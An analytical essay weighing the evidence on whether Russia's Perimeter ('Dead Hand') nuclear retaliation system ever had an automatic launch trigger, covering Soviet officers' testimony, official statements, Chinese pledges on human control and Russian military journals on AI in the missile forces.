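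Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, concluded that the Soviet Union never built this system, and that Perimeter, which people often mistake for it, is a means of communication. In the comments below the post, he wrote more bluntly that Perimeter did not and does not have an automatic response. The phrase "fully automated" comes from Podvig's English translation and may not rule out a crew. But Belyakov is very unlikely to have been asking for Perimeter as Yarynich describes it if that system was entering service the same year.

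Belyakov was writing at the time, for colleagues, and had no reason to hide an existing system from them, so his complaint is strong evidence that the Soviet Union had no automatic trigger in operation by 1985. It casts particular doubt on the account of Kataev, who worked until that year in what seems to be the same department under another English name. If the trigger had been working since the early 1980s, Belyakov, who headed the department, was asking for something the country already had.

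A complaint from 1985 rules out a trigger before that year but cannot show what happened afterwards. For the six remaining years of the Soviet Union, the evidence comes mostly from Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that Soviet documents show the command system has never operated in automatic mode, citing his own earlier post.

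### Perimeter step by step

The table follows Perimeter from activation to launch. "Agreed" means that the accounts covering a step match, which is weaker evidence than independent confirmation. For several of these steps, Podvig's 2025 paper relies on Yarynich's 2003 book. Yarynich and Blair had both been writing about Perimeter since 1993, and Yarynich may have been one of Blair's unnamed sources. Hines cites Blair's article in his notes on the trigger.

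| Step | Status | What the accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders switch the system on in a crisis | Agreed, but who does it is disputed | Blair has the General Staff send the message. Podvig writes that the national leadership must authorise it. |
| Sensors register nuclear explosions | Agreed, but their location is disputed | Kataev placed the triggers at the command missiles. Blair describes detectors at the radio station. |
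| Equipment checks for contact with the General Staff | Disputed | Blair, Thompson and Podvig include it. The records of Korobushin and Kataev do not. |
| The system waits, then shuts down if contact survives and no new attack appears | Unknown | Only Thompson gives a time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour. |
| A person or a circuit orders the launch | Disputed | Yarynich said the bunker crew decides. Korobushin and Kataev described a launch with nobody involved. |
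| Command missiles take off and broadcast the order | Agreed, but their basing is disputed | Kataev put them near the silos they serve. Blair has them cross all the missile fields from sites far away. |
| Surviving missiles fire without local crews | Agreed | How many would survive and respond is unknown. |

The notes of Kataev's account do not mention a check for contact with the General Staff. Without one, once a leader had unblocked the triggers, nuclear explosions near the sensors could have launched the command missiles while the leadership was alive and trying to prevent it. That would be far more dangerous than the system Yarynich described. The notes may have left out a check that Kataev mentioned. Surikov said that his trigger was for a leadership that was dead or unable to communicate, but the record does not explain how the equipment would have detected this.

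The significance of the first step also depends on the fifth. According to Podvig, Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. A "preliminary command" from the leadership connected the channels and authorised a reserve command post to act if explosions had occurred and the leaders and the General Staff's main post were gone. Podvig argues that leaders would not have found this command prohibitively hard to issue, because it was not yet an order to launch. That is reasonable if a crew still had to decide whether to launch, but with an automatic trigger the preliminary command would be the last human decision.

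Podvig is confident that the response was never automatic, but he writes that it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had. They may have been free to judge the situation, or they may have been under orders to launch once the conditions were met. If they were under such orders, Perimeter would amount to pre-delegation with very little discretion.

### Why the witnesses contradict one another

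Confusion over names probably accounts for much of the conflict. Thompson reports that some people called Perimeter the Dead Hand, and the four BDM witnesses describe the system without using the name Perimeter. Korobushin may have meant the whole system, with its sensors and command missiles, and left out the crew because he considered it a detail. His remark that nobody needed to push a button could refer to the leaders or to the crews at the silos. Podvig made a similar point about some of Blair's later writing when he told a reader that launching missiles from their silos without a local crew has little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. Danilevich's two answers also fit together better if the first was about command missiles and the second about the trigger. Confusion over names doesn't explain Kataev's account, because he distinguished the two ways of launching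 and gave the name Dead Hand to the one without people.

Differences in date do less to reconcile the accounts. Korobushin spoke of "right now" in 1992, so the high command could in principle have rejected a trigger in the mid-1980s and accepted one later. But Danilevich served in the General Staff until 1990 and Surikov worked in the missile industry until 1992, and both would have had to miss the later decision. Kataev's date is too early for this explanation to work.

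It is more plausible that Kataev, at least, confused the design with what was deployed. His party department handled the development and production of new weapons, and he said it had no control over what the military did with them afterwards. According to Surikov, the party secretary for military industry had approved the design before Akhromeev stopped it. Someone who had seen an approved design and knew that the command missiles were in their silos might well have assumed that the trigger was in place too. Korobushin could not have made that mistake if he had advised against the design.

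Nearly all of these sources may have been boasting. Korobushin raised the system to show that an American plan to kill the Soviet leadership would have failed, and Hines remembered him revealing it "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". He therefore had an obvious motive to leave out the duty officer. Surikov claimed credit for the invention and blamed someone else for its rejection, but a designer who only wanted to impress would more likely have said that it worked. Yarynich was proud of Perimeter and wanted it publicised as a deterrent, and Blair was campaigning to take missiles off alert. These motives are reasons for care, but they don't show that any of the statements was false.

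Errors in the notes could have seriously distorted this evidence. The records of Korobushin, Kataev and Surikov all rest on English notes of conversations in Russian, so a reader cannot check whether Korobushin said *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) or *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated). The record of his answer also changes tense, from a system that Russia has in place to one that certain effects "would have" triggered. That may reflect a real hesitation, or only the way Mishulovich wrote up an hour's talk.

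The explanation that assumes the fewest errors in the sources is that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to be operated by a crew, and that TsNIIMash designed an automatic trigger for it, which the high command rejected. If this is right, Korobushin was speaking loosely or for effect, and Kataev mistook a design for a working system. This explanation fits the 1985 paper and the accounts of three of the five named insiders. It would be wrong if the trigger entered service after 1985, which no published document rules out.

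### What old testimony shows about the present

Insiders are most reliable about their own offices. Hines asked Danilevich about the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, whose book described a period of extreme crisis in the early 1980s. According to notes by Hines and colleagues, Danilevich recalled great tension but no war scare in the General Staff, and suggested that the KGB exaggerated because it understood little about military affairs. Kataev, however, remembered that his party department treated the same years as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. All three men may have described their own surroundings correctly. A defector who brings out documents avoids part of this problem. Hines put considerable trust in lectures from the Soviet General Staff Academy because an Afghan colonel had copied them, largely word for word, while studying there between 1973 and 1975.

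The officers' testimony is good evidence that Perimeter existed in the 1980s and of roughly how it worked, but it cannot show how Russia has configured the system since. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that he was not sure whether the crew's control was by then a key or some other switch, because Russia kept upgrading Perimeter. Thompson added that nobody in the United States had current information. Podvig accepts that procedures may have changed, but argues that the basic operations have probably stayed the same because the reasons for the Soviet arrangements still hold. He infers this from strategy rather than from evidence about the equipment. Russian officials have made more recent statements about Perimeter, but they had their own reasons for making them.

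The way BDM got its interviews suggests why China has no equivalent record. The Soviet Union was collapsing, its generals were retiring, and a Pentagon office was willing to pay for years of conversation with them. Even then, Hines needed three or four years to win the trust of some witnesses, and many were afraid to be alone with a foreigner. The party that built China's nuclear force still governs the country and commands its armed forces, so a retired Chinese general who described launch procedures to an American researcher would take a serious personal risk. If a Chinese engineer published a design for a sensor-driven launch system, outsiders would have no witness like Surikov to tell them whether the high command had rejected it.

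## Official statements and deliberate nuclear signals

Unlike retired officers, serving officials can know how their country's launch chain works today. But a nuclear deterrent works only through what an adversary believes about it, so an official who describes one is also trying to influence somebody's beliefs. The audience may be a foreign government that Moscow or Beijing wants to frighten or reassure, or the people at home who set the budget. *For Putin, Increasing Russia's Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad's Modernization* (Starchak, 2026) argues that Putin's main aim was to gain an advantage over the West, partly through a stronger nuclear threat, and that upgrading the forces was secondary.

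Audiences do not always react to nuclear signals as the speaker hoped. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and sent his economic envoy Kirill Dmitriev to Washington to describe it. The US treasury secretary publicly called Dmitriev a Russian propagandist, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, an article in a Columbia University journal. *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership* (Baev, 2026) reports that after that test and one of the underwater vehicle Poseidon, President Trump ordered preparations to resume nuclear testing, which Moscow's experts had apparently not expected. Neither Trump's order nor the treasury secretary's remark shows how well the weapons work.

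### When a statement counts as evidence

A statement is evidence that a government has a system only to the extent that a government without the system would be less likely to make it. An analyst can express this as the probability that officials would make the statement if they had the system, divided by the probability that they would make it if they did not. Multiplying the analyst's prior odds that the government has the system by this ratio gives the updated odds.

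Suppose an analyst thinks a country is equally likely to have or lack an automatic launch trigger, and its officials then boast of having one. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a boast was 80% with the trigger and 60% without it, the boast was only 4/3 times as likely with the trigger, and the analyst's estimate should rise from 50% to about 57%. If the chances were 30% and 3%, the boast was ten times as likely with the trigger, and the estimate should rise to about 91%. The second government's boast is stronger evidence, even though it boasts less often, because it would rarely do so without the trigger.

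The same calculation applies to silence. In the first country, the chance of silence was 20% with the trigger and 40% without it, so silence would have lowered the estimate from 50% to about 33%, a bigger change than the boast would have produced. Analysts can learn from silence where officials usually talk, but almost nothing where they never do.

Nobody has figures for these chances, and the chance of a bluff is especially hard to judge. A bluff is less likely when foreigners can check the claim or when the claim embarrasses the speaker. An analyst also has to apply the test separately to existence, capability, configuration and authority, because officials may be unlikely to invent a system but still willing to describe crewed and uncrewed versions in the same words.

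### Karakaev and Yesin on Perimeter

In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Podvig notes in his newsletter that the commander traditionally gives an interview around 17 December, the anniversary of the force's founding in 1959. The interview is an occasion to present the force as modern and ready.

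In an English version of Karakaev's answer published by the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, he adds that if Russia needs to retaliate, "the command for an attack may come from the system, not people" (Nosovsky 2017). This is poor evidence of Karakaev's exact words, because Nosovsky was writing five years later and in another language. Only the phrase "not people" seems to concern how the system is configured, and somebody paraphrasing the interview could easily have added it.

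Even if Karakaev used those words, they would not show that a machine decides. An order that Yarynich's bunker crew had decided to send would also reach a silo "from the system", by command missile.

Karakaev's confirmation is more useful for judging whether Perimeter was still in service. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, wrote in the same newspaper that Russia had taken it off combat duty in June 1995 under the START I treaty. (The Russian Defense Policy blog put a question mark after this claim in its English summary of his article.) If the system had been gone for 16 years, Karakaev could have avoided the subject. Lying was also somewhat riskier because American inspectors were visiting Russian missile bases under New START at the time. But a bluff would have served deterrence well. His answer seems to be moderate evidence that Perimeter was in service in 2011, and almost no evidence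 about whether it had an automatic trigger.

Karakaev's less dramatic remarks may be more informative. According to an undated DefenceTalk report, he told the newspaper Izvestia that the force was introducing fourth-generation automated control systems, each with triple-redundant communication links. Few foreigners would find this frightening, so he had less reason to invent it for a foreign audience, although it might have helped the force's budget. The remark is about how orders are transmitted, so it doesn't show who gives them.

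In November 2018, just after the United States announced that it would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Colonel General Viktor Yesin discussed Perimeter in an interview with the weekly Zvezda. Yesin had been chief of the missile forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* (2018) translates an Interfax-AVN report of the interview. Yesin said that the system "is functioning, and it is even improved". Asked whether it could guarantee retaliation after a pre-emptive attack, he answered that Russia would have few weapons left by then and could launch only the missiles that had survived.

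Yesin's remark that Perimeter worked but would act too late was less of a concession than it looks. A general who plays down his own side's deterrent is usually somewhat more believable, because the admission is awkward. But Yesin was arguing that if American missiles returned to Europe, Russia would have to abandon its doctrine of retaliation for one of pre-emption, and the remark supported that argument.

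"Improved" could mean a new radio, a new command missile or a change in who must act before that missile is launched. As *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* points out, Yesin did not describe how anyone switches the system on, or mention the sensors that supposedly let it work on its own. He had also left his post 22 years before he made the remark. Interfax ran the remark under a headline saying that Perimeter "has been modernized" and added several paragraphs of history, partly from a 2016 book on Russian weapons. A hurried reader could easily attribute those details to Yesin.

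### Medvedev's threat and Khalin's two modes

In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with Trump online. Trump warned that Medvedev was entering dangerous territory. Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. In the original Russian, he added that this hand does not exist in nature. He obviously meant this as a joke and a threat, though taken literally it denies that the Dead Hand exists. The next day Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

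As president until 2012, Medvedev probably knew how Russia had configured Perimeter at the time, but his post reveals none of it. He only needed Trump to recognise the name, so he could have written the same words about a crewed system, an uncrewed one, or one that Russia had scrapped. The likelihood ratio between any two of these hypotheses is therefore about one.

The American response doesn't confirm that the Dead Hand exists either. Trump was answering a public threat, and moving submarines would have made as much sense if his intelligence agencies considered the system a myth. The response does show that merely mentioning the Dead Hand can provoke a reaction, which gives Russian officials a reason to keep doing so.

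A much less famous statement by Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped upgrade a reserve command post in the Urals after 2005, is better evidence. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) quotes a publication in which Khalin wrote that the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Either Russian word alone could be loose usage, but he contrasts the two, so he very probably meant a mode with people and a mode without them. Retired generals do boast about their projects, but Khalin would have been unlikely to name two modes if the post had only one.

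Khalin's sentence describes what the system can do, but does not show which mode Russia uses or whether anyone would switch modes in a crisis. Podvig adds that the automatic capability is not entirely new and that it existed in the 1980s, although a Soviet document shows that the forces were not using it then. This goes further than his 2006 comment that Perimeter had no automatic response. It would also help reconcile the retired officers' accounts. If the equipment could run without a crew but the high command refused to let it, one officer might honestly remember a working system and another a rejected one.

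Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an operator at such a post turns a key after seeing a red light or the light's signal turns the key directly. He worries more about the earlier steps, when the early-warning data are assessed and the leadership issues its preliminary command. But he also repeats a story from Yarynich's book, in which the missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. An automatic circuit would have raised readiness in every division, so a crew can make a difference.

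### Why hide a deterrent?

A device cannot deter an adversary who has never heard of it. The film *Dr. Strangelove* makes this point in a joke, which gave the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) its title. Yet the Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from its own diplomats. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when engineers were building it, said he was never told about it.

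Yarynich and Zheleznyakov answered that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders from launching on an ambiguous warning. Zheleznyakov told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". If this is right, Perimeter could serve its purpose without the Americans knowing about it.

The explanation fits Soviet strategy. According to Podvig, the forces had planned since the early 1970s mainly to ride out an attack and then retaliate, and such a plan needs reserve command posts and command missiles. But the explanation accounts better for why the Soviet Union built Perimeter than for why it kept the system secret. Announcing it would have reassured Soviet leaders just as much and also deterred the Americans. The wish to restrain leaders explains only why Perimeter could serve its purpose in secret.

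Ordinary military reasons probably explain the rest of the secrecy. An attacker who knew about the command missiles and their radio links could try to destroy or jam them first. An attacker who knew that Soviet leaders had to switch the system on would have a motive to strike before they did. The Soviet armed forces also hid a great deal out of habit.

It is also unclear how well Perimeter would have restrained anyone. The hotheads' best argument for launching early was that the missiles might not survive the attack, and Perimeter does nothing to protect them. As Yesin said, it can launch only those that are left. It would have calmed a leader who mainly feared dying without any retaliation, but one who feared losing most of the silos would still have had a reason to launch early. Both men were also recalling Perimeter's purpose more than 20 years later, and someone who had worked on a plain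 communications backup might have described it in the same flattering way.

The Soviet Union would have been about as likely to stay silent in peacetime with an automatic trigger as without one, so its secrecy is weak evidence that it had none. Some readers think a government with a trigger would have advertised it. But under the proposal that Belyakov described in 1985, the leadership would have notified the adversary only when it activated the automatic system in a crisis. Podvig presumes that it would have activated the system by issuing the preliminary command early.

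### Chinese promises and silences

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most direct statement about machines in nuclear command that a Chinese leader has endorsed, but people often overstate its scope. Shanahan, who calls the agreement nonbinding, paraphrases it as ruling out AI as a replacement for human judgment in both authorising and executing a launch, while the White House account mentions only the decision. France, Britain and the United States used much broader wording in a 2022 UN working paper, but did not mention AI.

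| Text | What people are to control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and US working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | How much machine work is compatible with "human control and involvement" |
| White House account of the Biden-Xi meeting, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Machines that assess warning, transmit orders or fire the missiles |
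| Shanahan's paraphrase of that agreement, 2025 | Authorising and executing a launch | Machines that assess warning |

A government that always keeps an officer in the launch chain could accept the wording of the Biden-Xi agreement, but so could one with an automatic trigger that leaders switch on in a crisis, if it argued that switching it on was the human decision. The agreement slightly lowers the odds that Xi wants software to choose when to start a nuclear war, because having accepted it would embarrass him if such a plan came out. It gives almost no information about how China's warning centres or launchers are configured.

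A government that omits a promise isn't necessarily hiding something. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI included the pledge of human control over nuclear use, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same pledge in the 2022 paper, so the deletion was poor evidence of a change in American launch procedures.

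Votes at the United Nations need the same caution. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. A government might have opposed it or abstained to keep an automatic option, but one with no such plans might have done the same because it disliked outside rules for its nuclear forces, objected to one clause or distrusted the sponsors. A delegation's explanation of its vote can be more useful than the vote, since an objection to a particular clause shows what the government does not want to promise. But the objection may come from lawyers who know nothing about the equipment.

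China's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge may well be sincere, but it doesn't show whether China has adopted a launch-on-warning posture. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, when it had no way of launching on warning. If China adopted that posture, it could still make the pledge by treating an enemy's launch as the first use.

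China's description of its alert levels has the same weakness. In April 2026, China said that it raises its alert level under nuclear threat and launches a counterstrike after an attack. Its 2013 defence white paper had used very similar words. Between the two statements, China built hundreds of silos and began launching warning satellites. Because the description barely changed despite these developments, an analyst cannot use it to tell which arrangement China has now.

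By not specifying when a counterstrike would begin, Beijing keeps its no-first-use pledge intact while American planners still have to consider that China might launch before incoming warheads land. But Chinese officials rarely discuss launch procedures under any circumstances, so their silence is weak evidence of which posture China has adopted. Russian silence is also less informative than it used to be. Baev writes that during the war in Ukraine, Russia has released less official information and tightened censorship of expert debate. A Russian commander who avoided the subject of Perimeter would have stood out more in 2011 than now.

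Outsiders can check some statements against equipment. Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile warning system. In a study funded by a US European Command programme, Baev finds no material sign of advanced cooperation beyond limited joint missile defence exercises. China's large radars do not look like Russia's Voronezh models, which is good evidence that China did not copy them, but Russia could have helped with software or training without changing how the antennas look. Putin had a reason to advertise the partnership whether or not much came of it.

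### How a remark becomes a confirmation

Officials often say less than news stories about them suggest. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. It then added that unnamed "reports" had identified a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand that would launch missiles automatically. Putin's remarks, as the article quoted them from the Kremlin, referred only to the command system in general. An analyst who cited the article for "Putin's plans to upgrade the Dead Hand" would be combining his remarks with the article's background information, and later authors might repeat the mistake by citing the analyst.

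A much faster example began on 26 September 2026 with Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The Danish outlet and its partners had studied Russian military procurement records, which are reasonable evidence of building work. But the word "reactivated" implies that Russia had switched the system off. Podvig rejected this because nobody had ever deactivated it. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) put his correction in its headline on 28 September.

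By then the story had reached the Russian government's newspaper. An article in Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) on the modernisation of Perimeter credited the British and Danish journalists, but its headline stated their conclusion as fact. The article also said, without giving a source, that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command missiles. It quoted a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", who is almost certainly Valery Yarynich. A Western researcher could now write that a Russian government newspaper had confirmed both the upgrade and the AI, even though the upgrade claim came from the Danish investigation and the AI claim has no known origin.

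Other Russian outlets gave different accounts. On 28 September the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) quoted Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher, who said that Russia had never switched Perimeter off and had modernised it. The next day Sputnik Serbia (2026), also a Russian state outlet, called the Western claims about a renovated bunker and a reactivated Perimeter untrue. On 1 October Life.ru (2026), a tabloid site that acknowledges funding from a Russian ministry, promised to explain how the Dead Hand's "neural network" would send NATO back to the Stone Age, in an article illustrated with a picture made in ChatGPT.

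Within five days, Russian state media published articles that confirmed the upgrade, denied it and attributed the launch decision to AI. None of these articles passes the test, because journalists reacting to a foreign story could have written them all without knowing anything about the system. Most of the uninformative coverage stemmed from a single investigation. Khalin's sentence about the two modes was the only new evidence on configuration, but it got far less attention than the word "reactivated".

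## Russian military journals as evidence of official intent

Russian officers also write about command and automation for one another, in journals that few reporters read. Their articles are more technical than what generals tell newspapers and are seldom written in response to foreign headlines, so many analysts use them to work out what the armed forces intend. This has worked for some articles and failed badly for others, because the same issue can contain proposals, lessons for junior officers and one side of an argument.

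### Who writes, and why

*Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), founded in 1918, is the Defence Ministry's monthly journal of military theory. The Peter the Great Military Academy near Moscow, which trains officers for the Strategic Missile Forces, publishes a narrower technical collection, *Izvestiya* (Proceedings). Serving officers, academy teachers and researchers at the ministry's institutes write much of this literature, alongside retired generals and engineers from the firms that build the equipment.

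Many contributors to Russian military journals write partly for their careers. A Russian officer who wants a doctorate has to publish first, and a modest mathematical model is a safer subject than the failings of the General Staff. Other contributors want something from their readers. In 2010 Vitaly Shlykov, a retired colonel who inspired Russia's military reforms, discussed network-centric warfare, which links sensors, commanders and weapons through one network. McDermott and Bartles report that he said senior officers did not understand it very well, but well enough to "put fire under" the arms industry. A burst of articles about networks might therefore show what reformers wanted factories to build, but very little about how commanders would fight.

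Some authors disagree with one another. McDermott and Bartles divide post-Soviet theorists loosely into traditionalists, who wanted to adapt the experience of the Second World War; modernists, who wanted to update doctrine and weapons; and revolutionaries, who wanted to overhaul the armed forces completely. An accurate quotation from any one group can therefore misrepresent Russian thinking as a whole.

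American intelligence analysts gave a similar warning during the Cold War. *Review of the Soviet Ground Forces* (Houy, 1983) is an issue of a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) periodical based on the Soviet military press. Its preface explains that Soviet articles served specific purposes, often to set a good example, motivate soldiers to work harder or reward outstanding ones. Officials checked every article against Communist doctrine before publication, and each contained some propaganda. The DIA still thought the articles well worth reading as professional literature. But an article praising a crew for mastering a new computer may have been meant to reward that crew and shame lazier ones, which would make it poor evidence that the computer worked.

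### The closed Soviet edition and the open Russian one

For most of the Cold War, *Voennaya Mysl* circulated only among Soviet officers, and it also had secret versions. In the early 1960s, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, passed articles from a top-secret version to the CIA and MI6. Contributors to that version still had careers to protect, but they were not writing for foreigners and could discuss nuclear operations in detail.

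Anyone can subscribe to Russian military journals today. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) uses Russian military articles collected from a commercial database. A Russian author and the officials who clear the article now have to assume that NATO analysts will read it.

The missile academy's call for papers (2024) for a conference on "intelligent" control systems shows how articles are cleared for publication. Each article for *Izvestiya* needed a favourable review from a recognised specialist, a finding on whether it contained state secrets, and a certificate that it was fit for open publication. Participants had to give their security clearance on the application form, and they could submit material by secret post or over a classified network. Articles were limited to eight small pages, too few to describe a real design. Even the sample equation in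 the formatting instructions is military, combining the chance that an enemy finds a target with the chance that he then destroys it.

Because of this clearance, an analyst can learn very little from what the open journals leave out. If officers were studying an automatic launch trigger, the work would go through the secret channels, and the open journals would look much as they do now. The clearance also distorts how often each subject appears. Articles about fuel trucks may be common because the missile forces care about fuel trucks, or because nobody objects to publishing them.

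### Weighing an article

An analyst should first establish whose practice an article describes and whether that practice already exists. Five checks then help, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Find out what post the author held. Someone who runs a system knows more about it than a doctoral student with a model, though a senior officer may only be trying out an idea.
2. Identify the body behind the article. A ministry institute that leads its field can get ideas funded, but it also has a field to promote.
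3. Look for the same idea over several years and from unconnected institutions. Repetition counts for little if the authors are borrowing from one another.
4. Look for contracts, tests or deliveries that match the function in the article. A similar name is not enough.
5. Look for a regulation or manual that obliges officers to work in the new way.

The fifth check would settle most arguments, but analysts can rarely make it. Current Russian regulations are secret, and McDermott and Bartles, who had no access to them, worked out the army's planning methods from journals, training material and conversations with former officers. Procurement is usually the best check available.

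Procurement reports also need careful reading. In April 2011 the Polish trade magazine Altair reported that the missile forces had begun introducing a fourth-generation command system (*Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN*, 2011). In 2015 and 2016 the Defence Ministry was still announcing the introduction of what was probably the same system. An analyst who treated each announcement as a delivery would probably have counted one system three times.

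### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

The best-known misreading of a Russian military text is of a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff. The newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier* reprinted it in February 2013. In the passages quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The story of General Gerasimov* (2023), he wrote that wars "are no longer declared" and that a prosperous state can descend into civil war and foreign intervention within months or even days, citing the uprisings in North Africa and the Middle East. The Internet Governance Project points out that Gerasimov was asking scientists to help the military understand a way of fighting that he attributed to the United States and that Russia might one day face.

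A year later Russia had seized Crimea and was fighting covertly in eastern Ukraine, and the speech began to look like a plan. In July 2014 Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia's security forces, posted a partial translation of it on his blog with his own comments. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no ‘new way of war’* (2018) quotes him as saying that he used the words "Gerasimov Doctrine" because he wanted "a snappy title". He included a warning in the text, but the title spread much more widely. According to Riddle's *Russia’s armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*, parts of the Western press came to believe that Gerasimov had published a blueprint for the war in Ukraine. In *Foreign Policy*, Galeotti (2018) wrote that the doctrine did not exist and that, to his "immense chagrin", he had created the term.

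A 2018 commentary from ICDS, an Estonian think tank, listed the retraction among the "strange turns" in the Western debate about Russia. Galeotti still thought that Russia posed a "real, but different" challenge. A defender of the original reading could also argue that Gerasimov described enemy methods because he wanted to copy them. The argument is not absurd, because McDermott and Bartles note that Russian military publications use the term "anti-access/area denial" (keeping an enemy's forces out of a region) only for foreign armed forces, although Russia has the weapons for it. But the speech alone cannot show that Gerasimov meant to copy anything.

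The first check, the author's post, would have made this mistake worse, because hardly anyone in the Russian armed forces outranks Gerasimov. Asking whose practice he was describing would have caught it, and checking procurement would have helped too. Puranen and Kukkola show that before 2022 Russian theorists increasingly argued that armed struggle was no longer the defining element of war, while the armed forces kept developing weapons for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. Puranen and Kukkola warn that the journals do not entirely match how the ministry prepares for war.

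### When the journals came first

Journal debate has sometimes preceded a real change. In 1965 a Colonel Vorobyev argued in *Voennaya Mysl* for larger raiding forces that would move ahead of the main army and attack the enemy's nuclear weapons and air defences. In the mid-1970s, according to Houy, Soviet planners began to heavily emphasise raids by battalions and regiments. From the spring of 1981, Polish military journals discussed an "operational maneuver group", a raiding force of at least a division. The articles were written as if readers already knew what it was, so the DIA inferred that Polish forces had been working with the idea for some time.

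Soviet authors were more guarded and wrote about the "mobile groups" of the Second World War. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* listed the term as historical in 1978. Yet in March 1981 the chief of staff of Soviet forces in Germany criticised a new book for not discussing how to control mobile groups, and that September the army newspaper praised airborne troops for supporting mobile groups in a large exercise. The DIA concluded that "mobile group" was a code word for the new formation.

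This case does well on most of the checks, because a senior commander was among the authors, the idea recurred in two countries and armies practised it. The strongest evidence is probably a Polish lieutenant colonel's complaint that exercises were using the group too indiscriminately, since a critic has little reason to invent the exercises. The same officer wrote that theory had been "surprised by practice", because the first serious analysis came out of exercises. The Polish articles of 1981 therefore followed the change, while Vorobyev's 1965 article came well before it, when a reader could not have known whether anyone would adopt his proposal.

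Network-centric warfare is a more recent example. Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* traces how Russian specialists studied Western experience with it, and how reforms that began in 2008 then created a new national command centre, introduced automated command systems and cut the number of stages through which orders pass from 16 to 5. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that, under the pressure of war, Russia no longer prioritises a single comprehensive automated system, so even an idea that reaches procurement can lose priority. Successes like these are also easy to pick out afterwards, because a monthly journal prints many proposals that lead nowhere and few of those become case studies.

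### AI for supplies, guards and staff work

*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023), by the Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov, is the fullest guide to Russian writing on AI in the missile forces. It draws mainly on military journals for running the forces, early warning and command, and on international relations journals for strategic stability. The two sets of journals only occasionally share authors. A diplomat's assurance that people will stay in control is therefore weak evidence of what missile engineers are designing.

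Some of the most concrete proposals concern maintenance and supply. Stefanovich, in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, describes a 2015 model of automated logistics for mobile missile units. The expected benefits appear in Knowt's study notes on Shakirov's paper. These notes look machine-made, so they are only a rough guide. The designers reportedly expected to shorten the management cycle by a factor of 1.9, speed up decisions by a factor of 1.3 and double the chance that an order would get through under nuclear attack or jamming. Because this is a logistics model, the orders presumably concern supplies rather than launches. According to the same notes, a 2018 article proposed a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to predict when parts of missile systems would wear out, and the first test was on air-conditioning equipment.

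The use of AI to guard missiles has gone beyond proposals. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) cites Russian experts who describe AI as already in use to watch over fixed sites and the routes of mobile launchers. According to the Knowt notes, some launch sites are also defended by Dym-2, a remote-controlled weapon system that can work autonomously. A headline about an autonomous weapon in Russia's nuclear forces could therefore be accurate but refer only to a gun that guards a launch site's perimeter.

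Decision support is closer to the launch chain. According to Saltini's Russian sources, AI already helps with daily activities and managing combat operations, and could also be used in planning retaliation. Vasily Burenok is probably the most authoritative author on military AI. Shakirov notes that he heads a Defence Ministry research institute and the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviewed Burenok's April 2021 article in *Voennaya Mysl*. Burenok expected AI systems to handle narrow tasks and, as the NATO Defense College review explains, considered algorithms for weapons easier to develop than automated command of forces. This suggests caution about automating command in general, though it isn't specifically about nuclear command.

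Others doubt that a machine could imitate a commander at all. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports the objection that a neural network can learn only from what experts know and what official documents and manuals contain. This is a serious defect for a battlefield commander who needs to surprise an enemy, but it might not bother a planner who wants a nuclear order carried out exactly as written.

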